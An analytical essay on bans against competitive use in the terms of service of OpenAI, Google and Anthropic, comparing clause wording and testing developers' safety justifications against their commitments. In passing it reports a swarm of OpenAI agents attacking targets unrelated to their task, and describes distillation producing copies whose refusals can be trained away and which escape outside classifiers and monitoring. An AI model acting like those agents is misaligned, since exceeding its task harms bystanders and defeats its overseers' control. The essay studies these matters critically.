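# Bans on competitive use in AI terms of service, and whether they fit developers' safety commitments

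## What the clauses are and how they could reveal a developer's priorities

A competitive-use clause is a term in an AI company's contract that forbids customers to use the company's models to build a competing AI model or, in some contracts, any competing product. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six well-known AI services from November 2025. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) barred users from training models on the service's output, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek allowed it.

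Some of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also say that safety guides how they build and release their models. A ban on competitive use is an ordinary commercial precaution, and it may also slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Anyone deciding how far to trust such a company with very powerful systems has reason to ask which purpose the ban mainly serves.

### How companies sell access

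Customers rarely get a copy of the model they pay for. It runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers send an input, such as a question or a document, and receive an output, such as text, code or an image.

Individuals mostly use AI models through an app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. A bookkeeping firm might use the API to build Claude into its invoicing program, and its clients would then use Claude without dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover people who sign up for the Claude app, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use the API, such as the bookkeeping firm. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) likewise cover individuals, and separate business terms cover its API and enterprise products.

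Cloud companies also resell access. Amazon hosts Claude on its Bedrock platform, and Google hosts it on Vertex AI. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer who buys access through a reseller must follow the reseller's policies as well as Anthropic's.

The main contract usually incorporates other documents, which bind the customer just as the contract does. For a business customer of Anthropic, these include a list of supported countries, extra terms for particular products, and the *Usage Policy*. The usage policy applies most widely, covering app users, API customers, reseller customers and the bookkeeping firm's clients.

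### Rules against harm and rules against competition

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is the provider's list of forbidden harmful or sensitive uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions, on matters from child sexual abuse material and malware to medical advice. These rules govern what people do with a model. Developers separately train models to refuse some requests and add filters, which match the policy only roughly. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

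The acceptable-use policy protects other people from the customer, while the competitive-use clause protects the provider's business. Using Claude to write phishing emails breaks the acceptable-use policy. A firm that uses Claude to develop a rival chatbot breaks the competitive-use clause, even if the chatbot harms nobody and helps children learn to read. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) draws much the same distinction between responsible-use terms and anticompetitive ones, and puts the latter among the "less noble ends" that contracts serve.

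The two kinds of rule can appear in the same document. Anthropic says the purpose of its usage policy is to prevent real-world harm, but the policy also bans training AI models on Claude's outputs without permission. In November 2026, OpenAI added a section on training substitute models to its *Usage policies* (2026) and gave a safety reason for it. Readers therefore can't determine a rule's purpose from the name of the document. They can't determine it from the penalty either, because Anthropic may suspend a business customer that it reasonably believes has broken either kind of rule.

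### Distillation and safety commitments

Much of the argument over competitive-use clauses concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Suppose a company wants a cheap model that answers questions about Portuguese tax law. It writes 20,000 questions, sends them to a leading model through the API and stores the answers. It then adjusts a small model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the small model's answers are close to the stored ones. The small model will now do better even on tax questions that were not in the training set, although nobody at the company wrote any answers. But if the 20,000 exchanges contain no example of the leading model refusing a dangerous request, this training will not teach the small model to refuse one.

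Distillation is cheap and common. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against it, puts the price of copying a model's abilities at as little as tens of dollars for a few thousand queries. It cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two small models from 2023 whose makers trained them on the outputs of proprietary systems. To the provider, a query sent for this purpose looks like any other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is therefore about who may distil whose model. Distillation is only one way to breach a broad competitive-use clause. The maker of the reading chatbot could breach one without training any model, by having Claude write the program's code.

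A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will limit the dangers of its models. It binds the developer, whereas an acceptable-use policy binds the customer. One such commitment, in OpenAI's Charter, concerns competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the Charter as committing the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another value-aligned, safety-conscious project if it comes close to building AGI first. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The paper acknowledges that this condition may never arise.

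### What a clause can tell about its author

A ban on competitive use is harder to interpret than a broken safety promise, such as skipping tests that a company said it would run before releasing a model. A company can keep every safety commitment to the letter and still forbid customers to compete with it, so inferring its priorities from the ban requires reasoning about what different kinds of company would do.

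Suppose that developers come in two kinds. Trustworthy ones would give up revenue to keep a promise about safety, and untrustworthy ones would not. Suppose also that 95% of untrustworthy developers and 90% of trustworthy ones would put a competitive-use clause in their contracts. Nobody has measured these rates; the figures are inventions that serve only to show the arithmetic. The strength of the clause as evidence is the ratio between them, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

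0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Updating a belief means multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds that a developer is untrustworthy, a probability of 50%, moves to odds of about 1.06 to 1, or 51.4%. The clause is therefore very weak evidence that the developer is untrustworthy. That would be true even if the developer had adopted it purely out of self-interest, because trustworthy companies also have investors and rivals and need to earn money.

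The actual rates for the two kinds of developer are unknown, but the overall rate is high. Klyman found in April 2024 that 22 of 30 developers had such a restriction. Six banned training models on their outputs, and 16 banned building a competing service. Five of the six consumer services that Pandit and colleagues examined had a training ban. When nearly all developers include a term, the two kinds cannot differ much in how often they include it.

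Leaving the clause out would be more informative than including it, at least on the invented figures. Only 5% of untrustworthy developers and 10% of trustworthy ones would omit it, so an omission halves the odds of untrustworthiness and lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. But a developer may also omit the clause for commercial reasons. DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters of its models, so that anyone can run or modify them, and it therefore has less to lose when others train on its outputs. On Klyman's count, DeepSeek was among the developers that banned competing services, while Mistral had no explicit ban. By the time Pandit and colleagues read the terms, the reverse was true. Changes in commercial position seem a more likely cause than a change of character in both firms.

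An act is stronger evidence when the two kinds of developer would choose it at very different rates. For example, a company might close the account of outside researchers because they published an embarrassing finding about the safety of its model, and cite the competitive-use clause as the reason. If 30% of untrustworthy developers and 3% of trustworthy ones would do this (again, invented numbers), the likelihood ratio is 10, and the same observer's probability that the developer is untrustworthy rises from 50% to 91%.

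The two acts differ partly in what the developer stands to lose. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or acts that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. A competitive-use clause protects the developer's revenue, so a company can give a safety reason for it without losing anything, whether or not it is sincere. The reason may still be true, since a rule can be both profitable and prudent, but it needs other evidence to support it.

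Unusual terms can reveal more about a developer's priorities than standard ones. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise the company. According to the post, Anthropic backed away from these clauses only after public criticism of similar terms at OpenAI. If the report is right, the concealment is the most revealing part, because a company confident in its own conduct would have less reason to hide such clauses.

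### Five checks

The existence of a competitive-use clause is weak evidence of a developer's priorities, so it is more useful to look at how the developer has drafted and used it. Trustworthy and untrustworthy developers might plausibly differ on five checks. These checks overlap, because one cautious legal department could produce poor results on several of them, so multiplying their likelihood ratios together would count some of the evidence more than once.

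The first test is whether a clause's scope matches the developer's stated reason for it, because checking this takes only the contract and that statement. OpenAI's reason is that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That danger arises only when somebody trains a capable model, so a clause that also covered using ChatGPT to help write a rival calendar app would be broader than the reason justifies. A clause can also be too narrow. A powerful copy without safeguards is dangerous whether or not it takes customers from the original, but a ban limited to competitors would allow anyone else to make one. A mismatch is modest evidence about the developer's priorities, since lawyers draft broadly out of habit. It is stronger evidence if the company defends the clause's full scope on safety grounds.

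Whether a developer exempts safety research could also reveal its priorities. A university group that trains a small model on Claude's outputs, to study whether unwanted behaviors pass from one model to another, is doing the same thing technically as a rival, but a developer worried mainly about danger has reason to want that study done. Klyman, citing earlier research on seven major developers, reports that none of them gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. OpenAI now expressly allows research, evaluation and benchmarking within the limits of its training ban, but the same policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five providers and concludes that researchers often have to guess whether their work is permitted. It proposes a standard research-use addendum that would permit good-faith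 studies under ethical oversight. Without that oversight, a rival could use the exemption by calling itself a research group.

Another test is whether a developer accepts the limits it places on others. Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies trained their models on content scraped from others and now want to prevent the same thing from happening to them. The consumer contracts are similarly one-sided. Pandit and colleagues found that four of the six companies (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) train on users' inputs and outputs unless the user opts out, but forbid users to train on outputs. Business customers can get better terms. Anthropic's commercial contract, for example, bars the company from training on their content by default. OpenAI has also placed a potentially expensive limit on itself by promising to stop competing under certain conditions.

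It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a developer enforces its ban evenly. If the danger is a capable model without safeguards, the developer should respond the same way to a feared rival, a business partner and an obscure start-up that have done the same thing on the same scale. But Anthropic can approve exceptions to its ban, and OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its usage rules case by case, after weighing the proposed use and its safeguards. Such exceptions can serve safety or reward favored companies. A company with a limited staff will sensibly pursue the largest violations first, so unequal treatment counts against a developer only when the cases are similar.

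Outsiders can make that comparison only if the developer discloses what it enforces, and against whom. Klyman found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely explain how they enforce their policies. None of the six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues examined made clear which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. Court records didn't provide this information either. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had sought damages or an injunction under such terms, and developers had enforced them only by suspending some accounts. Developers have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since fully describing their detection methods would help people evade them. They could reveal much less about those methods by publishing only how many accounts they closed under the competitive-use clause, how many they closed under the acceptable-use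 policy, and how many of those decisions they reversed on appeal.

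## What the contracts say

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have one contract for consumers and another for businesses. All six restrict building rival AI models, but they differ in what else they forbid and what exceptions they allow. For example, a firm that trains a spam filter on a model's answers could comply with one contract and breach another.

### The clauses in force

OpenAI's consumer terms, effective 1 January 2026, bar users from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The current version of its business contract, the Services Agreement, took effect the same day and still carried that date in late October, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The ban on competing models has the same wording in the version OpenAI published in May 2025 and in its edition for US government buyers, which the government's purchasing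 agency approved in April 2026.

Developers who build on Google's Gemini models accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026), which took effect on 23 March. ConductAtlas found no newer version in October. Users of Google's consumer products accept its general terms (Google, 2026), which took effect on 30 July. Anthropic's consumer terms date from 8 October 2025. Its commercial terms take effect for each customer on the day the customer accepts them or first uses the service.

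| Contract | What the customer may not use | What the customer may not build with it | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Output | Models that compete with OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | Output | AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Some classifiers; tuning of OpenAI's own models |
| Google, consumers | AI-generated content | Any machine learning model or related AI technology | None |
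| Google, Gemini API | The services | Models that compete with the services | None |
| Anthropic, consumers | The services | Any competing product or service, including any AI model | None |
| Anthropic, businesses | The services | Any competing product or service, including competing AI models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |

Google's consumer terms are the strictest about training, because they forbid using output to train even models that don't compete with Google. For example, someone who trains a recipe sorter on answers from Google's chatbot breaks the terms. Developers who use the Gemini API may train models that don't compete, but not on "Grounded Results", the answers that Google composes from its search results, or on data from Google Maps.

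Only Anthropic forbids using its models to build competing products that are not themselves models. If a software company had a provider's model write the code for a note-taking app that competed with one of the provider's own, it would break Anthropic's competitive-use clause. It would break OpenAI's or Google's only if it also developed a competing model.

OpenAI restricts only what customers do with output, while Google's API terms and both of Anthropic's contracts restrict use of the service itself. The difference is smaller than it looks because output includes code and advice. An engineer who asks ChatGPT to debug a rival model's training program has arguably used output to develop that model.

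None of the five contracts whose bans depend on competition defines the term, although Google names two of its products as examples. It is hard to say whether a firm competes with its provider when it trains a model for its own use so that it can stop paying for the API. The firm doesn't sell the model, but the provider still loses a customer.

### OpenAI's exception for classifiers

OpenAI's business contract exempts two activities from the ban under a "Permitted Exception". Customers may use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute those models or offer them commercially to third parties. The contract gives classifiers and embeddings as examples. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Customers may also use output to fine-tune or customise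 models that OpenAI offers, a service it charges for.

Suppose an online marketplace uses an OpenAI model to label customer messages as complaints or ordinary questions, then trains a classifier on the labels. It may use the classifier to sort its own messages. If it sells the classifier to other marketplaces, the exception no longer applies, and the marketplace complies with the contract only if the classifier doesn't compete with anything OpenAI offers. A complaint classifier probably doesn't, but a filter for abusive messages might, because OpenAI offers a moderation tool.

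The condition about distribution also suggests that the ban can cover models a firm trains for its own use. If in-house models never competed with OpenAI, in-house classifiers wouldn't need an exception. A firm that trains an in-house text generator on OpenAI's output should therefore assume that the ban applies. The inference isn't certain, since lawyers sometimes add needless exceptions to reassure customers.

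The exception dates from 2023. In March, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from using output to develop competing models, and the clause listed no exception. By August, its business terms (OpenAI, 2023) allowed customers to use output to develop classifiers that they did not share and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. The November 2023 terms kept both permissions. The wording on classifiers has not changed, but the second permission now covers customising OpenAI's models as well as fine-tuning them.

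Neither OpenAI's clause nor Google's names anyone who can grant further permission. But a signed order form overrides OpenAI's standard agreement where the two conflict, so a large customer can negotiate an exception. The agreement in turn overrides OpenAI's usage policies, so the classifier exception should still hold despite those policies' recent section on substitute models.

### Anthropic's section D.4

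Anthropic's ban for business customers is section D.4 of its commercial terms, a single sentence in three parts. Part (a) forbids customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". Customers also "must not attempt to" do so, so a firm can breach the contract even if it abandons its rival product before launch.

The words "access the Services to build" make a breach depend on why a customer uses the service. A company building a rival to Claude accesses the service for that purpose if its engineers ask Claude to write the rival's code, but not if it uses Claude only for payroll. Marketing is less clear, because advertising copy helps sell a product but doesn't build it.

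D.4 doesn't specify what the product must compete with. Anthropic's consumer terms refer to products that compete with "our Services", and if D.4 means the same, what it bans depends on what Anthropic offers. The commercial terms define the services as Anthropic's API keys, any other Anthropic offering that refers to those terms, and all related tools. A customer's product could therefore start to compete when Anthropic launches a similar one, even if the contract and the customer's conduct stay the same.

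Part (a) then gives two examples of what it forbids: training competing AI models and reselling the service. The ban is not limited to these examples, because section M.6 provides that the word "including" is not limiting. The resale example has to be read with section A.1, which lets customers build Claude into products for their own users. So a bookkeeping firm may sell an invoicing program that uses Claude, but not access to Claude on its own.

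Part (a) ends with "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", and it is unclear how much of part (a) this exception covers. It may cover only reselling, because it directly follows the ban on reselling, with no comma. It may also cover everything in part (a), and Anthropic's help pages do treat permission to train models as something a customer can obtain. The clause sets no criteria for approval and no deadline for an answer. Courts often interpret ambiguous terms against the party that wrote the contract, but section M.6 is meant to prevent that by treating neither party as the drafter.

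Part (b) forbids customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the service. Part (c) forbids them to support anyone else's attempt at any of this, and does not expressly limit the ban to customers who know what the other party intends. A data supplier therefore risks breaching part (c) if it sells Claude's answers without asking how the buyer will use them.

A business customer has less freedom to train models than D.4 alone suggests. D.4's wording allows it to train models that do not compete, but the business is also bound by the usage policy, which has a broader ban on training without permission.

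App users face a different uncertainty. Their contract with Anthropic forbids developing competing products, "including to develop or train any" AI or machine learning model. Read strictly, this means every model counts as a competing product, so a student who asks Claude for help training a program to recognise handwritten digits has broken the contract. The phrase could also be read more loosely, as only an example of what a competing product might be, in which case the student hasn't broken it. The looser reading makes more sense, but the word "any" counts against it.

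### The terms that give the ban its force

Four other parts of Anthropic's commercial contract determine the possible consequences of breaching D.4. The first concerns ownership. The parties agree that the customer owns its outputs, but Anthropic transfers its rights in them only "[s]ubject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". A customer that breaks D.4 therefore risks a dispute over whether it ever received those rights. It is unclear how much the customer would lose, because Anthropic transfers only the rights it has, "if any". OpenAI does not make its transfer conditional on compliance.

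Suspension is Anthropic's quickest remedy. Anthropic must describe a material breach and give the customer 30 days to fix it before ending the contract, but it can suspend all access if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's own users, is breaking D.4. It promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but accepts no liability for data or profits lost in the meantime. OpenAI's 2025 contract also allows suspension if the customer "violates the Agreement", but doesn't mention belief.

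The customer must also indemnify Anthropic against third parties' lawsuits related to a breach of D.4, by defending it and paying what the court awards. If a customer trained a chatbot on Claude's outputs and a publisher sued Anthropic over passages that the chatbot reproduced, the customer would bear the cost, which the contract does not cap. The customer could also lose its own protection, because Anthropic defends customers against intellectual property claims only for use that complies with the terms.

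The contract makes customers much less liable for Anthropic's own losses. It excludes claims for lost profits and limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with no exception for D.4. If a customer that pays $40,000 a year for Claude trained a model on Claude's outputs and used it to take $10 million of business from Anthropic, it would owe Anthropic at most $40,000 in damages, although Anthropic could still ask for an order to make it stop. OpenAI's terms protect it better, because a customer that breaks its training ban can owe it lost profits, and the cap of 12 months' fees does not apply to wilful misconduct. For Anthropic, threatening to cut off access is probably more useful than threatening to claim damages.

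Neither company lists its ban among the terms that stay in force after the contract ends. Anthropic's list ends with a catch-all for terms that must survive to fulfil their purpose, but OpenAI's has none. A former OpenAI customer that kept old output could argue that it is now free to train on that output.

Anthropic can also rewrite the ban. New terms bind business customers without a signature 30 days after Anthropic posts them or gives notice, but they don't apply retroactively. A customer that objects may leave at any time, but leaving is hard for a firm whose product depends on Claude. OpenAI also gives 30 days' notice of changes it judges material. Its changes generally don't apply to order forms that both sides have already signed, so customers with negotiated contracts get more stability than Anthropic's standard terms offer.

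The government edition of OpenAI's contract is a useful comparison because the buyer had unusual bargaining power. The government must sign any material update, and the edition drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI. Any suspension for a violation goes through the government's own disputes procedure. But the ban on developing competing models is the same as for other customers. This is only thin evidence that OpenAI will concede a good deal about enforcement before it concedes the ban, since procurement law required many of the changes and federal agencies may not have wanted to train rival models.

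### Anthropic's help article on training

Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives a plainer account of the ban, with safety and commercial reasons for it and lists of permitted and forbidden uses. Its main statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic first tells customers that they may not use its services to train or develop AI models without its written permission, then that they can use outputs to train models that do not compete with its own. The permitted examples are tools for sentiment analysis, content categorisation, summarisation, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. The forbidden uses are general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation, reverse engineering of training methods, and "[u]sing Outputs as training targets for models".

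A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. If a shop distilled a sentiment classifier from Claude, the targets would be the positive or negative labels Claude gave to product reviews. If the ban on targets covers every model, it rules out the ordinary way of building such a classifier, which is the first tool on the permitted list. The shop would need a workaround, such as having Claude write sample reviews and paying people to label them, so that the classifier was trained on Claude's text but learned to reproduce human labels. It is even harder to tell how the ban applies to a summarisation tool, because its targets are passages of text and it generates text itself.

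The article makes more sense if all the forbidden uses are examples of training a competing model, the subject of the sentence that introduces them. It would then forbid using outputs as targets only when the resulting model competes with Claude, and the shop could train its classifier. The statement about written permission might be a loose summary of the same rule, or the article might itself be the written permission for the tools it lists.

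A customer can conclude that it may not train a general chatbot on Claude's outputs, and that Anthropic is unlikely to object to a simple classifier. But it can't assume the contract gives it a right to build one, because Section D.2's list of policies that bind the customer includes the usage policy but not the help article. The article also doesn't specify how freely a summarisation tool may write before it counts as open-ended text generation. App users can rely on the article even less, because their contract uses the word "any". A business planning to depend on a model trained with Claude's outputs should get written permission.

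OpenAI's exception is stricter about selling classifiers, but it is part of the contract and depends on whether the customer distributes the model, which the customer knows and controls. Anthropic's customers must rely more on the company's judgement, which gives Anthropic wide discretion over whom to permit. The inconsistencies could be the result of hurried drafting just as easily as a plan to keep that discretion.

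### How the wording has changed since 2023

Google's first generative AI terms, from March 2023, banned using the services to develop any machine learning models or related technology. Its 2026 consumer terms restrict the use of AI-generated content rather than the services as a whole, but they still apply to models of every kind.

In February 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* banned models that compete with two products, the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. On 2 May 2024, Google widened the ban to models that compete with "the Services" and kept the two products only as examples, so the ban now extends to other developer services under the same terms. Both 2024 versions also forbade customers to use Gemini to power another API, but the 2026 version has no such rule.

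Google's cloud business had made a similar change a year earlier. In May 2023, its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with the Google Cloud Platform, unless Google permitted it in writing. By September 2023, Google had extended the ban to models that compete with any service or software under the customer's agreement. Such changes are fairly easy to trace for the Gemini API because Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* links to 15 earlier versions from May 2023 to October 2025.

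Anthropic's terms have become more generous, mostly to businesses. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023) took effect on 6 September and covered both app users and API customers. It forbade them to develop products that "supplant or compete with" Anthropic's services, and the ban extended to training any AI model. Anthropic kept its rights in outputs and authorised customers to use them only for permitted purposes. A breach ended the contract automatically and without notice. For business customers, the ban now refers more narrowly to "competing AI models". They have also gained a conditional transfer of rights in outputs and 30 days to cure a breach before termination. App users have gained the conditional transfer too, but their clause still refers to any model.

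Anthropic has also dropped the word "supplant" from both contracts. That word would have covered a model that a firm trained to replace Claude and used only internally. The firm can now argue that such a model doesn't compete with Claude, though the usage policy would still require permission to train it on Claude's outputs.

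## The safety reasons developers give, set against their commitments

Anthropic has published the fullest safety case for a competitive-use clause, in two documents. In its help article on training, Anthropic warns that models trained on Claude's outputs won't have its safety measures, and that it can't monitor how anyone uses them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, adds that by building powerful models, the company may help other developers build equally dangerous ones sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

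Anthropic also gives a commercial reason in the help article. It says that customers who train competing models on Claude's outputs are using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors, and that it expects customers not to undermine its products.

In its November 2026 usage policies, OpenAI gives the loss of safeguards as its reason for banning the training of substitute models. Google's terms contain a ban but no explanation.

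Anthropic gave a further reason in June 2026, when it defended limits in its model Claude Fable 5 that researchers had criticised. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company cited its terms of service, industry practice and national security. A spokesperson said the US and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up.

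### The safety case

Together, the safety reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. A model trained on a leading model's outputs can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.
2. The original developer can't see how people use the copy or stop them from misusing it.
3. Help from a leading model lets other developers build dangerous systems sooner, possibly with weaker safeguards, and leaves everyone less time to prepare.
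4. Forbidding competitors to use the model prevents enough of this harm to justify the cost to customers.

Anthropic states versions of the first three but not the fourth. Without the fourth, the argument supports only some kind of precaution, not this ban.

Many safeguards aren't part of the model, which strengthens the point about lost safeguards. Anthropic's February report lists classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards, and manual checks on users who want an exemption. All of these run on systems that Anthropic controls, so a customer who trained a model on Claude's answers would get none of them. The copy might learn to refuse some requests if the answers included refusals, but if its maker published the parameters, anyone could train the refusals away and nobody could recall the model.

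### Whether rivals lack safeguards

The claim about rivals is most plausible for developers such as China's Moonshot, which publishes powerful open-weight models. The trade publication Forkast reported that British and American government institutes flagged significant cyber capabilities in Moonshot's Kimi K3 four days before its release in July 2026. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without outside filters or monitoring, so Anthropic could fairly say that Kimi K3 lacks commensurate safeguards.

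This would be harder to say of every competitor. Anthropic's clause covers OpenAI and Google, which have their own safeguards, and start-ups that haven't yet built anything dangerous.

Anthropic's own safeguards have also had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The lapse was much less dangerous than publishing an unguarded model, since the public couldn't use the platforms, but it shows that a developer's list of safeguards is a poor guide to how well they work.

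In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He concedes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and says every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

The monitoring premise is true, but it applies to any model that a customer trains, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. Suppose a chemical company trains a toxicology model on Claude's answers, and a shop trains a general chatbot on them. Anthropic can't monitor either model. The toxicology model is probably more dangerous, but only the chatbot clearly competes with Claude. The usage policy fits the safety argument better, because it requires permission for training whether or not the model competes. The premise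 is also irrelevant when a rival's engineers ask Claude to write code, because those requests pass through Anthropic's servers, where the company can inspect them.

### Speeding up other developers

Anthropic's Risk Report lists three ways the company may speed up other developers. Those developers can distil its models, learn from leaked secrets or by studying how Claude behaves, and benefit from Anthropic's commercial success, which draws investment into AI and increases the supply of computing power.

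A competitive-use clause can reduce distillation and perhaps some of the studying. It does nothing about the effect of Anthropic's success, which may be large, since any investor deciding whether to fund a rival laboratory will have noticed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in November 2026, in the largest stock market launch ever.

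Anthropic also concedes that it doesn't know whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall risk. A footnote in the Risk Report gives reasons for both. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, less time to improve safeguards, and less time for governments to regulate. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It may also bring the most advanced AI while developers still use today's relatively safe training methods, and before computer hardware becomes so plentiful that progress is even more abrupt.

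The point about democracies doesn't support a ban on all competitors, because slowing a start-up in Lyon or Chicago does nothing to preserve the democracies' lead and could shrink it. The national security reason that Anthropic gave in June doesn't support one either. Both reasons support restricting developers in particular countries, and Anthropic already has a separate list of the countries it serves.

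A better defence of the clause comes from a promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In that case, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes no such promise when an ordinary rival is close behind. Anything that slows rivals, including the clause, therefore makes Anthropic's most demanding promise more likely to apply.

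This argument has logic to it, because a company with a two-year lead can delay six months and stay ahead, while a company with a two-month lead may not think it can delay that long. But Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, and the obligation lapses once it no longer believes so. The argument will therefore persuade only people who already trust the company to make that judgement honestly.

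### Competing products and permission to compete

None of the four premises explains why Anthropic bans using Claude to build competing products that are not models, because a firm that uses Claude to write a rival note-taking app is not copying or training a model.

The Risk Report argues that being a frontier company lets Anthropic develop safety practices, show that they are affordable and speak to governments with authority. A defender could therefore say that this part of the clause helps safety by protecting Anthropic's revenue, but the same argument would justify any term that made Anthropic money, including a higher price or a ban on criticising its products. Anthropic's wish to protect its product offerings is a simpler explanation, and the help article gives it.

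How a developer treats safer rivals can also help show whether its ban is meant to promote safety or protect its business. A laboratory with stronger safeguards than Anthropic might accept outside inspection and want to train its next model partly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic would have little reason to refuse if it worried mainly about weak safeguards. But if it worried mainly about losing customers, this laboratory would be an especially serious threat, because it would appeal to the same safety-minded buyers.

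Such a laboratory can ask for written permission, but it would have to describe its plans to a competitor. The clause sets no criteria for approval, so even a laboratory with the strongest safeguards could be refused.

Anthropic could offer training permission to any developer that met the standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy and let an outside reviewer confirm it. The policy already describes the arguments that a developer should be able to make before it builds various dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. In the policy, Anthropic also promises that if all the developers of highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay its own work until it does. The policy makes a senior officer responsible for reviewing major contracts for consistency with it.

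Anthropic has reasons to hesitate. A rival might meet the standard when it applied and drop its safeguards after training, when Anthropic could not take the abilities back. Anthropic would also be giving away something expensive, which is a legitimate reason to hesitate but a commercial one.

### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter contains the clearest promise by any developer to put safety above competition. In it, OpenAI pledges to assist another project because it is concerned that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI would settle the details in separate agreements, and it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

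The pledge doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's ban on training competing models, because the two apply at different times. A safety-minded laboratory may not train on OpenAI's outputs today, but OpenAI would have to help that laboratory if it came close to AGI first. The two are still in some tension, because if OpenAI's outputs would help such a laboratory, the ban makes it less likely to get close enough for the pledge to apply. OpenAI would also judge whether the project was sufficiently "value-aligned".

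It is no longer clear how seriously OpenAI takes the pledge. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier OpenAI post, restated it as a reason to think that the company's incentives favoured a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, that does not include the pledge. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a different and weaker commitment, because a company can collaborate on a safety problem for a few months and then go back to competing.

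Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. The documents don't quite support that. The new principles don't mention the pledge to step aside, so they don't withdraw it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But Altman also promised that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, and it has made a poor start by leaving readers to guess whether its most demanding promise still stands.

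OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from 30 November 2026, that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. The company can consistently welcome rivals who do their own research while refusing to supply them with training data. But if competition itself makes AI safer, a ban on helping competitors has a safety drawback, and OpenAI's stated reason for its training ban doesn't mention that drawback.

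### What Anthropic asks of itself

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, which could have meant pausing on its own. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

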